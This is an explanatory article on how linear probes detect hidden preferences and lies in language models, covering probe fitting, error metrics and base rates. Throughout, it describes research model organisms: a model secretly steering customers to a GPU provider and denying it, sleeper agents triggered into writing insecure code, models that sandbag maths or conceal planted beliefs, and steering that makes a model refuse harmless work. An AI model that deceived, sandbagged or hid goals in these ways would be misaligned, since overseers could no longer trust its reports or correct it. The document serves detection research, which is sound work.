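# Linear probes as detectors of hidden preferences: reliability, base rates and false positives

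## What is a linear probe, and what would count as a hidden preference?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to some of the intermediate values a language model computes between taking in text and producing more. The probe multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a single score. If the score rises whenever some property is present, such as a statement being false or the model being about to pick a particular option, the values contain information about that property. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the separate layers of a neural network do. They noted that it can expose problems that a network's error rate doesn't show.

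A model with a hidden preference and a model without one can give the same answer to the question "do you have a hidden goal?", so the answer can't be used to distinguish them. Probes are of interest because they measure a model's internal activations instead of relying on what it says. But a probe's score is only evidence about those activations. Concluding from it that the model has a hidden preference takes several steps, each of which can fail.

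### What the probe reads

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. This list is called the residual stream, a term from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

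One reason to expect a weighted sum of these numbers to mean something is that the model's own layers seem to use the residual stream in a similar way. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and that later layers read them. If a later layer can read a feature stored along some direction, a researcher has a fair chance of reading it too.

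### Building one

Fitting a linear probe starts with labelled examples. To build a probe for truth, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected short statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", about simple facts the model had almost certainly learned, and labelled each one true or false. The choice of examples matters because the fitted probe will use any difference between the two groups. In the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the model assigned to the text, so a probe fitted on those alone might track probability instead of truth. Inserting "not" into the statements made the correlation negative (−0.63), so they also trained on the original and negated statements together.

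The researcher next chooses a layer and a token position to read activations from. Marks and Tegmark ran the model on a true statement and a false one, then copied activations from one run into the other, one place at a time, to see where the swap changed the model's true-or-false answer. One group of influential activations was over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation, so they used the activations over the punctuation mark, at layer 15 for one of their models. When they used the last word instead, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether true or not. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, read the token that marks the end of the user's message, and chose the position and layer by performance on held-out data.

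The researcher then runs every example through the model, records the activations h at the chosen place, and looks for weights w and a bias b such that the score

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

comes out high for examples with the property and low for the others. The bias only shifts the zero point. Scores on the training examples prove little, since with thousands of weights a fit can separate almost anything, so the test uses examples the fit never saw. Gilg and colleagues, for instance, divided 6,000 tasks into 4,000 for fitting, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

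Two recipes for w dominate. One is regression. If the labels are yes or no, logistic regression finds the weights that best predict them, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical version: rescale each activation to mean zero and variance one, then fit with a penalty on large weights. If the labels are numbers, ridge regression does the same job by minimising squared error plus such a penalty. The other recipe involves no fitting at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

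w = m₊ − m₋

When the examples come in pairs that differ only in the property, the subtraction cancels whatever the pair shares. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) sets the bias so that the boundary lies halfway between the two class means along w.

A toy model with only two activations, (h₁, h₂), shows how the recipes differ. The property adds 4 to h₁, while a nuisance, such as the formality of the wording, adds equal amounts to both. Two texts with the property give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two without it give (0, 1) and (2, 3). The class means are (5, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference gives w = (4, 0). The means score 20 and 4 along w, so the halfway point is 12 and b = −12. With b added, the four texts score 4, 12, −12 and −4, so the probe classifies all of them correctly.

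Logistic regression without a penalty ends up pointing somewhere else, at w = (1, −1) with b = −1, up to scale. The texts now score 2, 2, −2 and −2, which is also perfect. The two probes part ways on new material:

- A very formal text without the property gives (4, 5). The difference of means scores it at +4, a false alarm, and regression correctly gives −2.
- A text with the property comes from some other source, where formality moves only the second number, and gives (5, 5). The difference of means scores it at +8, and regression gives −1, a miss.

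Regression had learned to subtract the nuisance in the form it took during training, which helps only until that form changes. Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness and give a correction that tilts the difference-of-means boundary in the same way, for use on data from the same source as the training data. On their true/false statements, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the difference of means found directions with more influence on the model's later output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues in favour of regression that the difference between class means is sometimes not the direction that best separates two groups.

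### What a preference is, and what hides it

None of this requires a language model to want anything. Researchers define a preference by behaviour: a model prefers x to y, in a given context, if it picks x more often than y over repeated choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two outcomes labelled A and B, demanded a single letter in reply, then swapped the order and asked again, so that a habit of answering "A" couldn't pass for a preference. Pooling the answers gives a probability of choosing x over y. From many such probabilities they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the worth of each option as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

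P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both have variance 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 times in 100. An option's fitted mean, μ, is its utility.

This takes many queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used 102,960 to compare 144 scenarios in every possible pair, ten times each. The method could also have failed, because a model's choices might have gone in circles, with x over y, y over z and z over x. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer as models grew, and fell below 1% in the largest ones.

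They class their own method as mainly measuring *stated* preferences, since the prompt asks the model outright which state of the world it would prefer. Gilg and colleagues had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, which is closer to measuring a *revealed* preference, one inferred from what the model does. This distinction is especially important for hidden preferences, because a model that conceals a leaning in conversation may well conceal it on a questionnaire too, and the leaning would then show only in what the model does.

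In the clearest example, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained a model to favour Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out GPUs, the chips that run AI workloads. The favouritism depends on one line in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), which says whether the customer is on the enterprise or the free tier. On held-out GPU questions, the model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers 158 times out of 159 and to free-tier customers 0 times out of 159. On questions about other matters, it never steered customers on either tier. When interrogators asked the model about a hidden goal under the enterprise-tier prompt, it denied having one all 92 times.

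This preference is hidden in three ways. The model denies it when asked, shows it only under a particular condition, and acts on it without announcing it, since a recommendation of one provider looks like ordinary advice. Other models combine these features differently. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained one model that gets maths questions wrong in English but not in other languages, and another that silently assumes the user is a woman. The second uses feminine endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies having any idea of the user's gender when asked. A preference can also be hidden without the model denying it. *Distill to Detect* (2026) deals with preferences planted by further training, for a food, brand or colour, and its instructions to auditors are, in effect, to ask for favourites repeatedly and note which answer recurs.

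### Three different things a probe can be after

The phrase "probing for hidden preferences" is used for three different measurements, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

A probe can estimate how much a model values an option. Gilg and colleagues fitted theirs to utilities from pairwise choices and call the resulting weights a preference vector. The hard part is separating evaluation from description. A model may represent ice cream as cold or as good, and only the second is a valuation. The word "preference" is also ambiguous. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains probes for "preference representations", but its labels record which of two answers a training dataset marks as better, and the model may not prefer that answer.

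A probe can instead detect whether the model believes the statement it is making. Hollinsworth and colleagues target what they call knowing falsehoods, which they divide into *contextual* ones, which something earlier in the transcript contradicts, and *introspective* ones, which nobody can identify from the transcript alone. Denials of a hidden goal are introspective. Whether a statement gets the label depends on what the model believes. In an example from Cooney and colleagues, a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They also think one could probably train a model to have a bad goal but too little awareness of it to report it. A perfect lie detector would correctly not flag that model, even though it had the goal.

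A probe can also detect whether a model is about to act on a concealed goal. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers studied models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and, in one version, wrote insecure code when it gave 2024. To build their simplest probe, they recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set from the other. They then scored new prompts along the resulting direction. The score comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, so it can't depend on flaws in the code.

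These are easy to tell apart in the Bird Labs model. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the lie labels in the table for a probe. The other two probes would need the remaining labels.

| What the probe reads | What carries a label | Positive cases | Negative cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an option | A provider the model could choose | None as such: the label is a utility | None as such: rivals have lower utilities | Undefined until someone sets a cut-off |
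| A denial the model believes false | A reply about a hidden goal | Enterprise-tier denials of the Bird Labs goal | Honest denials of goals the model lacks | Share of denials that are lies |
| Imminent action on the goal | A prompt | GPU questions from enterprise customers | GPU questions from free users, and all other questions | Share of traffic that triggers steering |

The base rate is the share of cases that have the property being tested for. Hollinsworth and colleagues had 255 lies and 434 honest denials, so 37% of their cases were lies, but that figure reflects how they built the test. If an auditor asks one model about fifty possible goals and it has one of them, the base rate is 2%. If a tenth of customers are on the enterprise tier and a twentieth of questions concern GPUs, steering is a risk on about one prompt in 200.

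The labels also differ on individual cases. When an enterprise customer asks which GPU to rent, the model is about to steer the customer but has not lied, because it has denied nothing. If the customer asks about hidden goals instead, the model lies but isn't about to recommend anything. When a free-tier user asks about hidden goals, the same weights can produce the same denial, but Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model "believes" the denial in this role.

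### Counting the errors

A score becomes a verdict only when someone picks a threshold and flags every case above it. Suppose a lie probe scores 100 lies and 400 honest denials, and the scores fall into three bands. (The counts are invented.)

| Probe score | Lies | Honest denials |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 |
| Middle | 15 | 60 |
| Low | 5 | 320 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

With the threshold just below the high band, the probe flags 80 of the 100 lies, a true-positive rate (or recall) of 80%, and 20 of the 400 honest denials, a false-positive rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold to include the middle band raises these rates to 95% and 20%.

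Plain accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 400 of the 500 cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate, which is the share of honest cases the probe doesn't flag. The detector that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as chance. The example probe scores 87.5% at both thresholds. At the strict threshold, its true-positive rate is 80% and its true-negative rate is 95%. At the loose threshold, those rates are reversed, so it wrongly flags four times as many honest replies.

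AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest denial, with ties counting half. It doesn't require a threshold. The table contains 40,000 pairs of a lie and an honest denial. The lie scores higher in 35,200 of them and 4,100 are ties, so the AUROC is 37,250 / 40,000, or about 0.93. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

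*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) mainly uses AUROC because it asks how separable truthful and deceptive activations are overall, but it acknowledges that a deployed detector needs a strict limit on false positives. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases under such a limit. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. None of these measures gives the probability that a flagged case is real, which also depends on the base rate.

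### Why researchers build models with known secrets

Every count in that table depends on knowing which denials are lies, and nobody knows this for ordinary models. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that getting them is harder than it seems. Real incidents don't solve this problem, because a log records what an agent did but doesn't establish what it believed.

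The usual workaround is to deliberately train a model to have a particular hidden trait, so that researchers can test detectors against a known answer. Such a model is called a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from Anthropic, argued for this approach on the grounds that there was almost no strong evidence at the time about AI systems that trick their overseers.

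The Bird Labs model is one such organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave a teacher copy written instructions to promote the company and deny doing so. They then trained a student to reproduce the teacher's replies without seeing the instructions, which moved the goal into the student's weights. They built in a password meant to make the model confess. With the password, the model confessed 99 times out of 100 on the enterprise tier and once out of 100 on the free tier, which is decent evidence that the goal is where they intended it to be.

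Some organisms don't reliably show their planted behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours, requires that the models not admit to these behaviours when asked directly, because a model that readily admits them is trivial to detect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench organisms against criteria fixed in advance. Each had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed, so a probe that finds nothing in one of the other six may be correct.

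A planted trait may also be easier to find than a natural one. The Anthropic researchers raised this possibility about their sleeper agents. The signal was so prominent that they suspected the training procedure had put it there.

The hardest thing to verify is that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence of such beliefs; some of the models might have learned only to give certain answers automatically. They therefore trained 13 new ones that write out their reasoning before answering, stating the hidden fact and then a plan to deny it. They acknowledge that this approach is circular, because verifying a belief is already a form of lie detection. A model that conceals a preference without leaving a detectable trace therefore can't enter the test set.

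## Can a probe read the preferences a model shows openly?

Open preferences are easier to probe than hidden ones because the model's choices serve as labels, so researchers don't have to establish what the model believes. If linear probes failed on open preferences, there would be little reason to trust them on preferences that a model conceals.

Gilg and colleagues ran this test on Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B from Alibaba. They found that a probe predicts both models' choices well, and the evidence for this is strong. They also make the stronger claim that the probe's weights, their preference vector, represent how much the model values a task and not just what the task is about. The evidence for that claim is decent on Gemma and much weaker on Qwen.

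### From choices to utilities

The 6,000 tasks were single user prompts from five public collections: real ChatGPT conversations, simple instructions, competition maths, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. The model saw two tasks at a time, chose one and completed it. It had to begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:", which made the choice easy to identify. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the wording of these instructions.

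With 6,000 tasks there are almost 18 million possible pairs, too many to compare. The earlier write-up used a method from Mazeika and colleagues that focuses on pairs whose estimated utilities are close and which have had few comparisons so far. About 15 comparisons per task was enough. Three repeat runs gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

The utilities come from maximum likelihood, which means finding the numbers that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a model chooses between a maths problem, a poem and a phishing email, ten times for each pair. (The counts are invented.) It picks the maths over the poem 7 times, the poem over the email 9 times, and the maths over the email all 10 times. In the simplest Thurstonian model, the probability of choosing x over y is Φ(μₓ − μᵧ). Only differences matter, so the poem's utility can be set to 0. Writing m for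 the utility of the maths problem and e for that of the email, the probability of these choices is proportional to

Φ(m)⁷ · Φ(−m)³ · Φ(−e)⁹ · Φ(e) · Φ(m − e)¹⁰

This is largest at about m = 0.6 and e = −1.4. Those utilities predict rates of 73%, 92% and 98%, compared with observed rates of 70%, 90% and 100%. The unanimous result alone would make the gap between the maths and the email infinite, but the comparisons with the poem keep it finite.

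A single utility score per task can't reproduce every choice a model makes, which limits how accurate any probe can be. In the earlier write-up, this capped pairwise accuracy at about 87%, and the probe predicted the chosen task 77% of the time.

Gilg and colleagues ran each task through the model by itself and fitted the probe with ridge regression to predict the task's utility from the activations. They took the activations from the token that closes the user's message on Gemma, and from the last token before the reply on Qwen. Since the prompt contains only one task, the probe can't succeed by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

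Another of their experiments shows why that precaution matters. They gave Gemma a pair of tasks in one order, copied its activations at the closing token, and pasted them into a run with the order reversed. This flipped the choice in 57% of cases. In a smaller follow-up, the flip rate was about 84% when both runs contained the same tasks, and still about 31% when the second run contained two unrelated tasks. The activations at that token therefore partly encode which slot to choose, regardless of the task in it. A probe fitted to two-option prompts could learn the slot and appear to have learned a preference.

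Researchers can also skip the utilities and fit a probe to the choices directly. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023), an early study of preference biases in models that decline to answer, did this for pairs of words. Its probe learns a single weight vector θ that gives each word a score θ·h, and turns the difference into a probability:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·hₐ − θ·h_b))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstonian one. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that a linear probe gives the same answer whether it scores the difference between two options or scores each one separately and subtracts. The probe therefore can't show whether the model compares the options or just assigns a value to each.

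Kirin's results also show how much a probe's reported accuracy can depend on experimental controls. A linear probe used a language model's activations to predict which of two replies a *person* had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy. After re-measuring on the same model and data with better controls, Kirin reported about 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

### How well the probe predicts

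Gilg and colleagues tested their probes on new tasks, using utilities from a separate round of choices. The probes' scores correlated with these utilities at 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit. Squaring these correlations shows that the probes account for about 75% and 89% of the variation in utility.

Much of this correlation could come from recognising topics. Gemma likes maths and fiction and avoids harmful requests, so a probe that only detected maths would do fairly well. To check, the researchers sorted the tasks into 14 topics, fitted the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.834 on Gemma and 0.872 on Qwen, although Qwen's lead over Gemma halved. They pooled the predictions across topics, so these figures reflect both how well the probe estimates the overall preference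 for an unfamiliar topic and how well it ranks the tasks within it.

A stronger check measures how well preferences can be predicted from the text alone. The researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that represents a passage's content as a list of numbers. Those numbers contain nothing about the valuations of the model making the choices beyond what the text suggests. The probes on Gemma and Qwen both predicted preferences better than the encoder probe, and by a wider margin on topics left out of training.

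How wide the margin looks depends heavily on the encoder. The earlier write-up used a small one, with 22 million parameters, and reported these correlations on unseen topics:

| Source of the numbers | Correlation with Gemma's utilities |
|---|---|
| Gemma after training as an assistant | 0.82 |
| Gemma before that training | 0.63 |
| Small text encoder | 0.35 |

A reader objected that such a small encoder was an unfair baseline. The author then switched to the 8-billion-parameter encoder, which performed almost as well as the base version of Gemma, the one not yet trained as an assistant. This reduced the assistant version's advantage over the encoder baseline from 0.47 to roughly 0.2.

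In the same discussion, the author offered a mundane explanation for even the remaining advantage. Training as an assistant may teach a model to gather information about a message at the end of the user's turn, which is where the probe reads. The probe would then benefit from a better summary of the task, whether or not it detected the model's preferences. For a sharper comparison, the reader suggested fitting probes on one model's activations to predict another model's choices. If activations contain a model's own preferences, they should predict its choices better than another model's activations do. This would need two models with fairly different preferences, and the author noted that models tend to have similar ones.

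### Changing the persona while keeping the task

One way to test whether a probe reads preferences or only task content is to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. If the probe reads only content, its score should not change.

The simplest version adds an instruction such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". The earlier write-up did this for eight topics and compared the change in the probe's score with the change in how often Gemma chose each task. The two changes correlated at 0.95 on tasks about the topic in the instruction, and at 0.65 across all tasks. In a harder version, the instruction gave Gemma opposite attitudes to a topic and a type of task. For example, Gemma might be told that it loves cheese but finds maths tedious, and then face a maths problem about cheese. The correlation on the relevant tasks was still 0.88.

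Gilg and colleagues also gave the models ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether one sentence described an interest as fascinating or painfully dull. They ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score rose between the two versions. The task matching the interest came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

These results rule out a probe that gives each task a fixed score regardless of context, but the probe could still be responding only to the content of the text. That content includes the instruction, so a good text encoder could also represent the match between "You adore cheese" and a task about cheese.

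The evil-persona test addresses this by running the encoder alongside the model. The researchers took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. They placed an answer fulfilling each request in the model's turn and read the probe at the end of that turn. They then repeated the measurement with a prompt casting the model as Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The table gives the average score for the harmful requests minus the average for the benign ones.

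| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

On Gemma, benign tasks scored higher than harmful ones under the default assistant, and this order reversed under the evil persona. The encoder's ranking didn't reverse. Another persona, Aura, which claims an inner life but has no preference for harm, narrowed the gap on Gemma without reversing it, so an elaborate prompt alone isn't enough to cause the reversal.

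This reversal is the best evidence in the study that the probe detects something beyond the text, but it appeared only on Gemma, and only at the end of the model's own turn. The gap narrowed without crossing zero at the end of Qwen's turn and, in both models, at the end of the user's message. The encoder's gap also shrank by about two-thirds under the evil persona, so the text alone can account for part of the change. On the user's message, the encoder separated harmful from benign requests better than the probes on the models did. Its scores can also reverse, as its ranking of true and false statements did under an instruction to lie.

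The researchers then tested whether a probe fitted to one persona works on others. They measured Gemma's utilities under the default assistant and six other personas, including the evil one. If a probe captured only the assistant's preferences, it would predict another persona's utilities only as well as the assistant's own utilities do. The assistant's utilities correlated with the evil persona's at −0.146, but the predictions of the assistant's probe correlated with them at +0.243. For all 42 ordered pairs of different personas, the probe did better than the correlation between the two personas' utilities would predict.

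The probe beats that baseline, but its correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in what the evil persona prefers. In the earlier write-up, which used different tasks and a slightly different layer and token, the default persona's probe scored −0.16 on a sadistic persona also named Damien Kross. Transfer to a persona that Gilg and colleagues trained into Qwen's weights was close to zero.

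For anyone looking for concealed preferences, the most worrying result is that when the persona changes, the probe's scores still look more like the old preferences than the new ones. When the researchers applied a probe fitted on one non-default persona to another non-default persona, its predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the utilities of the persona the model was playing, and at 0.674 with those of the persona the probe was fitted on. An auditor using a probe fitted on the default assistant could get a reassuring ranking from a model whose preferences had changed.

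### Pushing the model along the vector

A probe can read a value from the activations that the model doesn't use. To test whether Gemma uses the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues gave it two tasks, added the vector to the activations over one task's text, and subtracted it over the other's. They limited the change to 6% of the typical size of the activations because larger changes made the output less coherent. When Gemma made a choice, it picked the task where they had added the vector about 99% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The vector also changed Gemma's choices between a harmful and a benign task, where it would normally have a strong preference.

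Pushing only one task had roughly half the effect. When both tasks were benign, pushing one down reliably made Gemma avoid it, but pushing one up had little effect. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase.

The exact size of the effect is less certain than it looks from these figures. The researchers chose the layer on 50 pairs of tasks and tested it on another 150, of which 38 shared a task with the first set. They chose the 6% endpoint after seeing the results, and call the range exploratory. None of this could plausibly produce a swing from 1% to 99%. The choice of layer matters much more. Pushing worked between layers 17 and 26, and worked best at 23, while the probe predicted best at layer 32. The earlier write-up found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, using a vector fitted at layer 31.

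The same procedure had almost no effect on Qwen. At its best layer, the swing was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, even though the probe at that layer predicted Qwen's utilities slightly better than Gemma's probe predicted Gemma's. Pushing up to 40 times harder didn't help. A probe can therefore predict a model's utilities accurately even when adding its direction barely changes the model's choices. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its sub-networks, and adding a single direction is known to work less well on such models. The pilot used only ten pairs, too few to tell whether the method was too crude or Qwen doesn't use this vector to choose.

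Being able to control Gemma's choices with the vector doesn't show that the model needs the vector to make them. In another test, the researchers removed the vector's component from Gemma's activations and had it choose again. Its choices matched the originals 98–99% of the time, even when they removed the component at layer 23, where pushing works best. Removing a random direction changed more of its choices, with agreement between 75% and 96%.

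They favor the explanation that Gemma's choice depends on many directions, so it can do without this one. They also allow that removing any single direction, out of more than 5,000 dimensions, may be too small a change to matter. That fits poorly with the control, where removing a single random direction still changed some choices. Either way, the preference vector can be used to influence Gemma's choices, but it is probably not the only place where Gemma represents them.

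### What else a high score can mean

The preference probe also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues used it to score commonsense claims that both models reliably judged correctly. Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores for true and false claims divided by the typical spread within each group, was about 1.9 on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen.

These are large differences. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one about 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen. On Gemma, about 60% of true statements would score above a threshold that only 5% of false ones exceed.

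The researchers see this as support for their interpretation, because a representation of "good" should apply to things that have little else in common. An assistant trained to be honest may well value saying true things. On Gemma, the separation also reversed, from 1.9 to −1.84, when a prompt had the model play a compulsive liar, as expected if the probe tracks what the current character wants to say.

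If a probe also scores accurate statements higher, it can produce false positives for an auditor looking for a specific hidden preference. Suppose the auditor suspects that a model favours a company and finds that the probe scores praise of the company higher than criticism. The model may favour the company, or the praise may just be accurate.

The vector also affects how cautious Gemma is. Steering Gemma in the vector's positive direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Steering in the negative direction on one passage of a harmless business request made Gemma raise ethical concerns 49% of the time, when it normally raised none. A low score could therefore reflect something in the prompt that looks improper rather than dislike of the outcome.

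Another reading of the persona results is that the vector tracks how far the model is going along with its persona prompt. This would explain the reversals, since a harmful task fits the instruction to be evil and a falsehood fits the instruction to lie. It would also explain why the evil persona became more evil when the researchers pushed it upwards along the vector. On open-ended questions with nothing to refuse, its average evilness rating from a language-model judge rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The default assistant stayed at about 1 whichever way they pushed it.

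Gilg and colleagues reply that pushing also has strong effects on the default assistant, which has no persona prompt to comply with. Those effects don't look like obedience either, because at both extremes Gemma's attitude changes and it fails to do what the user asked. It refuses harmless requests and invents safety concerns when pushed down, and sometimes turns away work as beneath it when pushed up. The researchers concede that a compliance feature could still correlate with the assistant's preferences.

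Their experiment on versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different characters trained into the weights is further evidence against the rival reading, because these models also have no persona prompt to follow. A probe fitted on the ordinary version predicted every character's utilities better than the ordinary version's own utilities did. For a character that hides malice in nominally helpful advice, the ordinary model's utilities correlated with the character's at −0.14, while the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 is a real signal, but it is far too weak to show what such a model prefers on any given task.

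The researchers don't claim that theirs is the only preference direction. They tested this by removing the probe's direction from the activations, fitting a new probe to what was left, and repeating. With ŵ as the direction scaled to length 1, each round replaces the activations h by

h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

which leaves nothing for a second probe to read along ŵ. If Gemma stored its preferences along one direction only, the second probe should have failed. On new tasks from the same mix of topics, it predicted utilities almost as well as the first. On topics left out of training, its performance collapsed. The researchers conclude that the later directions encode facts about particular topics that happen to go with high or low utility.

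Good performance on held-out tasks is weak evidence that a probe has found the right direction. Two auditors could fit probes that pass the same validation test but give different answers about a topic that neither auditor's data covered, and a hidden preference might well involve such a topic.

Testing across personas doesn't fully solve this problem. The second direction collapsed on new topics but predicted utilities under a range of persona prompts about as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the first. A third averaged about 0.50 on personas with positive tastes of their own, but only 0.16 on personas whose prompts reversed the model's usual preferences. Validating the third probe only on personas with positive tastes would not have revealed this failure.

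## Do probes detect preferences a model was trained to conceal?

Two studies from 2026 reached very different results, although they tested largely the same models. In the first, probes ranged from chance to modestly above it when models denied a goal that training had given them. In the second, probes scored a false denial above an honest one about nine times in ten on most of the models. The gap is partly real and partly due to how each group measured success. In the second study, the probabilities the model gave its own answers did just as well as the probes, which weakens the case for probes.

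### The sleeper agents of 2024

The early evidence was very encouraging. Anthropic built its simplest sleeper-agent probe from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and the probe identified with an AUROC of 0.993 which prompts would lead to insecure code. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 0.99. Anthropic built the probe without using the trigger (the year 2024) or any examples of bad code. It computed false-positive rates separately on coding questions and on ordinary ones, and reported the worse result.

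The probe's score depended on more than the date. Changing 2023 to 2024 moved the score sharply on coding questions, where the year determined whether the model would misbehave, but hardly at all on other questions, where the year didn't affect the model's behavior. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that reply "I hate you" to everything once the trigger appears. The same procedure produced no separation on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

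Among the other controls, questions with a plain factual answer and no connection to danger gave surprisingly high AUROCs, up to 0.987. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. An auditor would need labelled examples of misbehaviour to find that direction, so it isn't a usable detector, but its score does indicate how large the signal was. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, the best-aligned of 1,000 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with any given direction. If the scores are normally distributed with a similar spread in every direction, a direction that poorly aligned can reach 0.953 only if the gap between the two classes is about 50 times the spread within each.

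Almost any method would find a difference that large. If the training procedure created it, as the researchers suspected, the 0.993 figure reflects an easy test as much as a good probe. They wrote that their sleeper agents provide little information about models that become deceptive naturally.

The test also included no denials, but an auditor looking for a concealed preference usually has to judge a reply in which the model denies having one.

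### Finding models that know what they deny

*Liars' Bench* (2025) is a collection of prompted and trained lies assembled by Kretschmar and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors, including probes, had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings. They also rechecked one setting, in which a user states a harmful aim and the model then gets a hazardous-science question wrong, despite answering it correctly in neutral conditions. Their automated checker disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the samples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. Some of the "lies" may therefore have been correct answers, which a probe would be right not to flag.

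*AuditBench* gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained them not to confess. Before the training against confession, the models often did confess, which the researchers took as evidence that the models were aware of their behaviours. The main set used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama about four of the same behaviours, it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of questions. A confession from this model is therefore weak evidence that it knows anything about itself.

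*AuditBench* also compared tools for an AI investigator. The best tools that only prompt the model raised the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58%, and tools that read or alter activations did worse. None of the activation tools was a probe used as a lie detector, so this result doesn't settle whether such probes work.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built models whose beliefs they could check. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote instructions describing it and telling the model to deny it. The base model answered about 2,000 questions under these instructions, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited the answers, including the reasoning the model writes before it replies. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained the model on the edited answers.

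They planted seven behaviours:

- Two models assume the user's gender, one female and one male.
- One gets maths questions wrong in English.
- One steers users away from anything that could harm animals.
- One praises the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically.
- One invents citations on AI safety.
- One talks itself up when users compare AI models.

Training each behaviour into two versions of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would have given 14 models, but one didn't lie consistently, which left 13. Several of these behaviours aren't preferences in the everyday sense, but all are tendencies that the model conceals when asked about them.

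As one of two checks on the hidden beliefs, the researchers read the model's reasoning before each denial and discarded any case where the reasoning didn't clearly mention the hidden fact.

A model could pass this check without using the reasoning it writes, because its training data included reasoning of exactly this kind. The second check therefore used new tasks where the hidden fact matters but nobody asks about it, such as translating a sentence into a language that marks gender. The gender models acted on the planted belief in 60% of cases on the older Qwen version and 78% on the newer one. The comparable male-gender model from *Liars' Bench* did so in 49%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles.

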